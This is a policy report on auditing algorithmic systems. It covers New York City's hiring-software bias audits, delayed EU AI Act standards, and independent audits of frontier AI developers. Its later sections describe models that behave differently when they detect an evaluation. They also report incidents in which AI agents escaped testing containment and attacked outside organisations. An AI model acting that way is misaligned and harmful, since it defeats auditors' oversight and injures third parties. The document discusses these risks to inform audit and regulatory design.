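| Job 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 48 of 100 (48%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | 1.08 |

Group B has a lower selection rate for both jobs but a higher rate overall, because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. An audit of the merged data would give group B a ratio of 1 and group A a ratio of 0.92, which would give readers no reason to suspect a problem.

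The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they don't test for bias by age or disability. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standard. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores.

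### How the definition narrowed

The bill dates from February 2020, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. The council passed it in November 2021, and Bloomberg Government's *NYC Targets Artificial Intelligence Bias in Hiring Under New Law* (2021) reports that it became law without the mayor's signature, though he said he supported it. The law didn't explain what "substantially assist" meant, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define it in its rules, which went through two drafts.

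| Text | When a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement |
|---|---|
| Law, November 2021 | No definition |
| First draft rules, September 2022 | The employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to "overrule or modify" other conclusions |
| Second draft, December 2022 | The same, without "or modify" |
| Final rules, April 2023 | The same as the second draft |

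Under the final rules, an employer needs an audit if it gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and work experience 30 per cent each. If it weights all three equally, it doesn't need one, even though the software is identical and its scores may well rule out the same applicants. The employer chooses the weights and doesn't have to disclose them to anyone.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition. They read the 46 public comments on the second draft and found that software vendors had asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Industry groups wanted to keep the "substantially assist" test, while civil society groups, which included some of the paper's authors, wanted it removed because employers could use it to exempt themselves.

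Those comments can't have caused the narrowing, since they were submitted in January 2023 and the main restrictions were already in the September draft. The department also had no power to delete words that the council had put in the law, though it could have read them more broadly. The better evidence of lobbying comes from interviews in which people who knew about the drafting described pressure from vendors and large employers. The department said it made the December changes because it wanted a more focused definition. In response to the last round of comments, it widened one part of the rules, which had previously covered only tools refined with test data or similar checks.

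### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) measured how many employers were visibly complying. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and some companies already known to have published audits, and removed those with no likely connection to New York. They then drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

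The researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the results may not hold for warehouses or shops.

A missing notice doesn't prove a violation. The employer may not use such software, may use it in a way that falls outside the definition, or may send its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for the jobs. But the employer may also be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is still looking for an auditor, or has decided not to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance." It means outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

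The true compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. If a tenth did, the 14 audits would mean that about half of those employers had complied. If half did, the rate would be about one in ten. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using the tools for its New York jobs, so the law changed its behaviour without producing an audit. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told the legal news service Law360 that an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out" by deciding it isn't covered.

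Employers that do run an audit also have a reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 would give the plaintiff useful evidence. Several auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that.

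Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of these audits, so employers don't hide every bad result. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53 per cent. The team could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use.

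### Enforcement by complaint

The department has relied on complaints from the public. Its guidance asks people to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation, such as the use of a tool without notice. But an applicant who received no notice usually cannot know that a tool was used, let alone its name. The worst violations are therefore the least likely to produce a complaint. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

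In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had also not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

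No court has examined these 17 possible violations. But the review shows that poor staff work was part of the problem, since all 32 companies had published something for the department to check. It shows much less about employers that published nothing.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations matter most, because an inspector who sees how an employer uses a score can test that employer's claim to be exempt.

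The agency also changed in 2026. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and it has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's priorities. The rules on hiring software appear unchanged, so employers can still exempt themselves by adjusting the weights. Law firms now warn clients to expect stricter enforcement, and Timko and Schmidt give the same warning in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All of them sell help with compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, is one of the main auditors under the law.

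### What auditors say

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. Most liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

The auditors' biggest practical difficulty was getting data. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty to share them. Some auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements, and one said they had to be aggressive with vendors. Some clients insisted that a tool couldn't be biased because they had never collected data on race or sex. One client without such data assumed that half its applicants were women. Auditors also described colleagues guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's guidance forbids.

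An auditor acting in bad faith could manipulate the result fairly easily. One interviewee said there is so little guidance on sampling that an auditor could pick rows of data that "would give stellar results". In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) similarly criticize the rules for leaving auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers choose and pay their auditors, and many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. Two thought the payment itself could threaten their independence.

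### A new trade and a partial template

The law created work for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 of them, three of which produced more than half the reports. Other firms prepare companies for audits, advise them on fixing problems or certify that an audit was done properly. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their company built to automate the required tests. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said the audits had led clients to document their AI systems for the first time and to give more of their staff a say in how they use AI. These are real benefits, but the evidence for them comes from people who earn a living from the work. Two interviewees said broader consulting paid better than helping with the audits.

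The evidence that the law has served as a template is mixed. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still cites it as a first in the nation, and other places have since regulated similar software, though not always with audits. Colorado's rules on bias in insurance algorithms don't require independent audits. Illinois amended its human rights law, effective January 2026, to require notice when employers use AI in employment decisions and to ban discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). New York City's law, by contrast, only requires employers to measure bias. Both states could have acted without the city's example, so its influence on them is hard to judge.

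Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, in a standard format, for publication in one place. This would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours and stopped employers from quietly replacing old results, as the public logs described earlier do for web certificates. It would not affect employers that declare themselves exempt. To include those employers, a law would have to define covered tools by what the software does, regardless of how much weight the employer gives the result, or require employers to file their reasons for claiming an exemption.

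## Technical standards for the EU AI Act

New York City ordered companies to audit their hiring software but left auditors to work out much of the method. The European Union meant to avoid this problem with its AI Act of 2024. The Act sets general duties for companies that make high-risk AI systems, and European standards bodies were supposed to supply the technical detail before most of those duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The EU postponed the duties six days before that date. By August 2, the standards bodies had published one of the main standards, and it did not yet have legal force.

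"High-risk" covers AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI that performs a safety function in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

### How a harmonised standard works

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested in support of a law. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, are responsible for the ones on AI. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

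1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request, with a deadline.
2. Experts on a technical committee draft the standard and try to reach consensus.
3. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft, a stage called the enquiry, and then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

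After the last step, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators must presume it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. For example, the Act requires a company that sells CV-screening software to have a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and maintaining its product. The company can create its own system and try to persuade a regulator that it is good enough, or it can follow the harmonised standard and be presumed to comply.

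That benefit doesn't depend on what other companies do, so these standards don't have the network effect that held back DNSSEC. Many companies would probably have used them if they had been available.

### One standard with legal force

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline. The Commission issued a new request in June 2025, but sources differ on when the standards were then due. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2025, while the committee's slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. Most of the standards were unfinished on both dates.

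In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first version of a standard may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

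The first standard for the Act, on quality management, appeared in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and took effect on October 14 (Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). In July the committee had 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) on Portail Qualité, from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Of the 18, only the quality management standard gives a presumption of conformity under the Act. The others include background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

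| Subject of the standard | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published July 2026; legal force since October 14, 2026 |
| Risk management | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | Sent out for enquiry on May 28, 2026; publication forecast for May 30, 2027 |
| Transparency; human oversight | In development; enquiry once planned for January 2026 |
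| Cybersecurity | In development; experts began a full redraft in late 2025 |
| Quality of datasets; bias | In development |
| Conformity assessment (how to check a system against the Act) | In development; enquiry once planned for February 2026 |

The forecast for the logging standard comes from the draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. The quality management standard took about three months to go from adoption to legal force. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will be able to rely on it from about September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin. Standards that are further behind could easily miss the start of those duties.

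### Why the drafting took so long

In slides from September 2025, the committee gave three reasons for the delay: the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined were new to writing standards. In November, however, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for the committee.

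The two accounts are compatible, because the committee evidently found it easier to attract attendees than drafters. About 200 people registered for its November 2025 meeting, but the newsletter that reported this also appealed for more contributions to the draft on datasets. Those who did the drafting were under strain, and in March 2025 the committee published advice on coping with stress from heavy workloads (ETUC).

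Some of the disagreement was about substance. By late 2025 the draft on risk management had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, could not serve as the quality management standard, though using it might have saved some work. It found "foundational differences" between that standard and the Act in what "risk" means and what the management system is for. The two probably differ in whose risk counts. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page on the European draft, specifies that the draft isn't meant for managing risks to organisations themselves.

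DIN also notes that the draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and tolerate different amounts of risk, much as New York's employers can publish any impact ratio without breaking the city's law. However, a single limit could hardly suit both hiring software and medical devices.

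The Commission's quality checks also added work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Their checklist includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. These criteria are hard to meet for subjects like human oversight, where there is little settled practice to write down. The internet's engineers had usually tried out working code before they agreed on a specification, but JTC 21 started writing specifications while the law was still being negotiated, and few companies had any experience of complying with such rules.

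### Who could afford to take part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to the committee's survey of its members. It also argued that industry has to be central because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards.

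Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The survey also counts people, which may be a poor measure of influence if some experts can work on a draft full-time and others only attend occasional meetings.

Money affects who can do the work. EU law gives four organisations a special role in standard-setting, representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. They can send experts to the drafting groups, with the same rights as other participants. The EU funds them, but the grant to ETUC, which represents workers, averages €366,000 a year for all standards, not just AI. The environmental coalition gets €833,000 and appears mostly to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions. The Commission acknowledges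 that the long process and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for these groups. Small businesses have done better, since their organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management.

Wider participation can also slow drafting, because each new interest group adds comments that the drafters have to resolve. The October 2025 measures put speed first: six drafts went to a small group of "already-active experts", who are likely to come from organisations that could already spare the time. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

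### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. For the AI Act, it proposed that the high-risk duties start only once standards and other support tools were in place. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* became law on July 8, 2026, and entered into force on July 27.

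| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety functions in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Fixed dates tell companies when they must be ready. They also remove the incentive for a company with experts on the committee to prolong the drafting in order to delay its own duties. But the duties will now begin whether or not the standards are finished.

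The delay will have a lasting effect on some systems. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in mid-2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it may be exempt for years. Frequent software updates should limit the number of such cases, though the rule gives companies a reason to avoid major changes.

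The regulation attributes the postponement to the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and states that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The delay mainly hurts people such as job applicants, who must wait longer for the Act's protection. Some critics wanted the EU to go further in companies' favour. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal scholar's essay, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time.

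The missing standards were a difficulty, particularly for small companies that can't afford to design their own methods and defend them to a regulator. Postponement was still avoidable, because a company can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard. The Omnibus was also part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of regulation on European business. The late standards probably made it easier to argue for a delay that many companies would have wanted anyway.

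### The Commission's unused fallback

If standards are missing, the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules that it issues itself and that also give a presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so and preferred standards that reflect a consensus of industry and society. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime, and would reconsider common specifications if CEN and CENELEC delivered inadequate standards.

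This position protects much better against bad standards than against late ones. If the Commission had set a date after which it would write the rules itself, companies on the committee would have had a reason to settle their differences sooner. But the threat might not have been convincing. Commission officials had reviewed the drafts, but writing full specifications would have taken far more expert time, and the Commission itself believed experts were scarce.

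In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards, aiming to change the system as a whole (Adach, 2026, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The EU moved faster on these by having independent experts write a voluntary code of practice. The third draft, published in March 2025, contained two commitments for all developers, on transparency and copyright, and another 16 on safety and security for developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", the category that the Act's compute threshold helps to define. The final version came out in July, a year before the first harmonised standard.

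The code drew on comments from companies and others, but national standards bodies didn't have to agree on the text. The code was also easier to write because it consists of high-level commitments and practical measures for a fairly small number of developers, whereas the standards have to contain requirements that thousands of different products can meet and that regulators can test.

The code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which probably made it more acceptable to write it quickly. Developers can use the code to help show that they comply, but only a harmonised standard could give them a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. A similar code for high-risk systems might have been ready by August 2026, but it would not have given companies the legal certainty that the standards were meant to provide.

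## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

The EU's code of practice commits developers of the most capable models to a list of safety measures, and three American states make them publish safety plans. Outsiders would learn from an audit whether the companies do what they have promised. As of late 2026, the leading developers let some outsiders test their models, and Anthropic has begun to let evaluators work inside the company, but these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028.

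### What an auditor would need

Auditing an AI developer takes more than testing its public chatbot. Suppose a company says its newest model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. Anyone can try to get the public version to help, but an auditor needs inside access to find out how the company tested the model, what went wrong, and whether staff objected to its release. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed giving auditors privileged and secure access to private information, so that they could check a developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. The auditor could vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence, or release only anonymised or combined results. Avin and colleagues note that this arrangement also avoids several of the antitrust problems that arise when competitors share information directly.

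Auditors also need standards to audit against. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules, so two competent auditors should reach much the same result. AI safety has few such rules. In their 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing depends on meaningful safety and security standards and strong incentives to meet them.

An auditor's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their designs differ widely. They concluded that audits are unlikely to make companies accountable unless policymakers get the institutional details right.

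An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these details can matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. It's also much easier to recheck a chimney's emissions than a judgement that an AI company is careful enough.

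Some auditors need legal protection. A researcher who tests a system without the company's permission may lose access or face a lawsuit for breaking its terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. An auditor invited by the company may have signed a confidentiality agreement that prevents them from warning anyone about what they find.

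Finally, someone must be required to act on the findings. New York City lets employers keep using hiring software that does badly in a bias audit. An auditor who found that a frontier model was dangerous would achieve little under a similar rule.

### Testing by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested leading models before release. Government testers don't depend on the developer for income, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. But the voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American body in August 2024 gave it no power to stop a release.

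Developers also work with private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. METR's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) describes the terms of the evaluation with unusual openness. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 for several weeks before its release in August 2025. METR could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions that METR could not have settled by testing alone. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose the kinds of catastrophic risk that METR had examined.

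METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to its other published reports. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the conclusions, but readers cannot check, and a more damaging report might never have been published.

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When assessors do get confidential information, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

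According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September to giving embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company, access like an employee's to training, testing and deployment. Apollo wants these evaluators to try to confirm or refute each of a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

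An evaluator who works inside a company for years may also start to see things as its staff do. Financial auditors face the same problem. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, but embedded evaluators have no comparable rule.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author on both audit proposals, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework. AVERI is a non-profit think tank that works on how to make such audits effective and universal.

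Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest involves audits of particular systems over a limited period. The highest involves continuous checks strong enough to expose deliberate deception. Rival governments would need checks this strong if they signed a treaty on AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

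Deception is difficult to rule out because a system can behave differently during a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and made engines run cleaner during them. An AI developer could likewise give auditors a safer version of its model than the one it uses. The model might also detect the test and change its behaviour without the developer's help.

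This is one reason AVERI wants to audit whole companies instead of single models. Its auditors would examine information security, safety decisions, and the AI systems a company uses internally but hasn't released. A company audit should also stay relevant for longer, because developers may release several models between annual audits. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which affects company audits too.

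The levels would at least help readers tell a brief product test from a thorough investigation, since people call both audits. AVERI cannot make a developer accept either.

### Audit clauses in four state bills

Lawmakers in California and New York considered annual outside audits three times in 2024 and 2025, and none became law. Illinois succeeded in 2026.

| Bill | Earlier text | Final text | What happened to the audit duty |
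|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024: developers certify their own compliance | August 2024: annual outside audits from January 2026 | Added during drafting, then lost to the governor's veto |
| California SB 53 | July 2025: annual outside audits from 2030 | September 2025: developers disclose how they use outside evaluators | Dropped |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025: annual outside audits | June 2025: no outside audits | Dropped before the legislature passed the bill |
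| Illinois SB 315 | Not compared | May 2026: annual outside audits from January 2028 | Kept, but starts a year after the rest of the law |

Governor Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models by size, so the veto is weak evidence of his view of audits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are better evidence of resistance to audits, because both became law after legislators removed their audit requirements. Later amendments to the RAISE Act didn't restore them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither law requires an annual outside audit.

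Illinois based most of its law on those two, so legislators there could add an audit to disclosure rules that developers already had to follow elsewhere. This probably made the audit requirement easier to accept. The bill also had broad support from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Legislators passed it in May, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other organisations, so those disclosures can't explain why it passed.

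According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer therefore can't pay for an audit and then hide a bad result, as some New York City employers did with their hiring software. But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

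The audit criteria are a bigger weakness, because the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the risks from models that the company uses internally, but a developer that promises less on those subjects will find the audit easier to pass. Publishing the frameworks discourages this to some extent, since critics can compare companies' promises.

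The fines may also be too small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), a company could save money by skipping it and paying the fine, unless the state counted each missed requirement separately. Large developers would probably comply anyway to protect their reputations.

California has since started to prepare an auditing profession without requiring audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. Starting with standards has an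 advantage over the approach of New York City, which required audits before establishing how to do them. But California risks ending up with a register of qualified auditors whom nobody has to hire.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union makes a public authority, the European Commission, responsible for investigating developers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

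Under these powers, unlike under the Illinois law, the developer doesn't choose the investigator, and the body that receives the findings can stop sales. However, the Commission isn't obliged to inspect anyone regularly. The code of practice asks for outside evaluation of models that pose a systemic risk, but lets a developer skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

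The first major test concerns incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers.

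The Commission may not be able to punish either company for these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and both happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that they could still count as failures to assess risk. A broad reading of the exemption would leave a serious gap, because a model that escapes during testing can harm outsiders before it goes on sale.

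The public learned of both incidents because the companies disclosed them. An auditor with inside access might have found the weak containment before an agent escaped, or might have missed it, as the companies' own staff did.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's draft bill

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation in November. It has five parts:

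- mandatory risk assessments;
- outside testing and audits;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- limits on how fast AI systems can help build their successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model joins that work;
- government powers to pace the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the plan voluntarily. He expects competitors to copy good practices because job candidates and customers favour companies that have them, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". The spread of embedded evaluators since September gives that expectation some support. But companies can easily drop commitments they made under public pressure once the pressure eases, which is a good argument for putting those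 commitments in law.

A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to Congress, and that Politico obtained in October, was considerably more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it to the department.

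The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If an evaluator found badly neglected safeguards but no imminent disaster, the government might have no grounds to intervene. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

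*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's earlier policy ideas into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The November plan, which includes a power to block training, goes much further than the draft.

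### Whether audits protect incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, responded to Amodei's September proposal by alleging "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) makes a related commercial argument, that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly. One version of the charge is that large companies support audits because they can afford them and smaller rivals can't.

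An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, an invented figure, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, but only 0.05 per cent for one earning $10 billion. Audits of larger companies would cost more, though probably not twenty times more.

The Illinois law largely avoids this by exempting small companies. It requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A start-up below that threshold doesn't need an audit, however powerful its model. Companies just above it are at a disadvantage, but even for them an audit costs little compared with building a frontier model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about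 $140 million, so the audit would add less than 4 per cent.

The companies' own behaviour doesn't fit the charge very well either. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required annual audits. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If audits were an obvious way to hold back smaller competitors, the largest companies should have been more enthusiastic. But they disliked much else in the bill, so their opposition is only weak evidence about audits.

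Other parts of Amodei's plan could affect competition more. If the government controls how fast frontier AI advances, its rules could preserve the current ranking of companies. They could also hurt the leader, since a wait of 60 to 90 days would give its rivals time to catch up. The result would depend on which companies the rules cover and who writes them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to giving Amodei so much power even if his concern is sincere.

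The leaked draft is the best evidence for Sacks's charge, but it suggests a different kind of capture. A company that helps write the law can get evaluators it is allowed to pay, a high bar for government action and fewer state rules to follow. These terms would help Anthropic even if every competitor could easily afford an audit. Lawmakers could guard against this by having a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, much as the Gujarat experiment did with a central fund.

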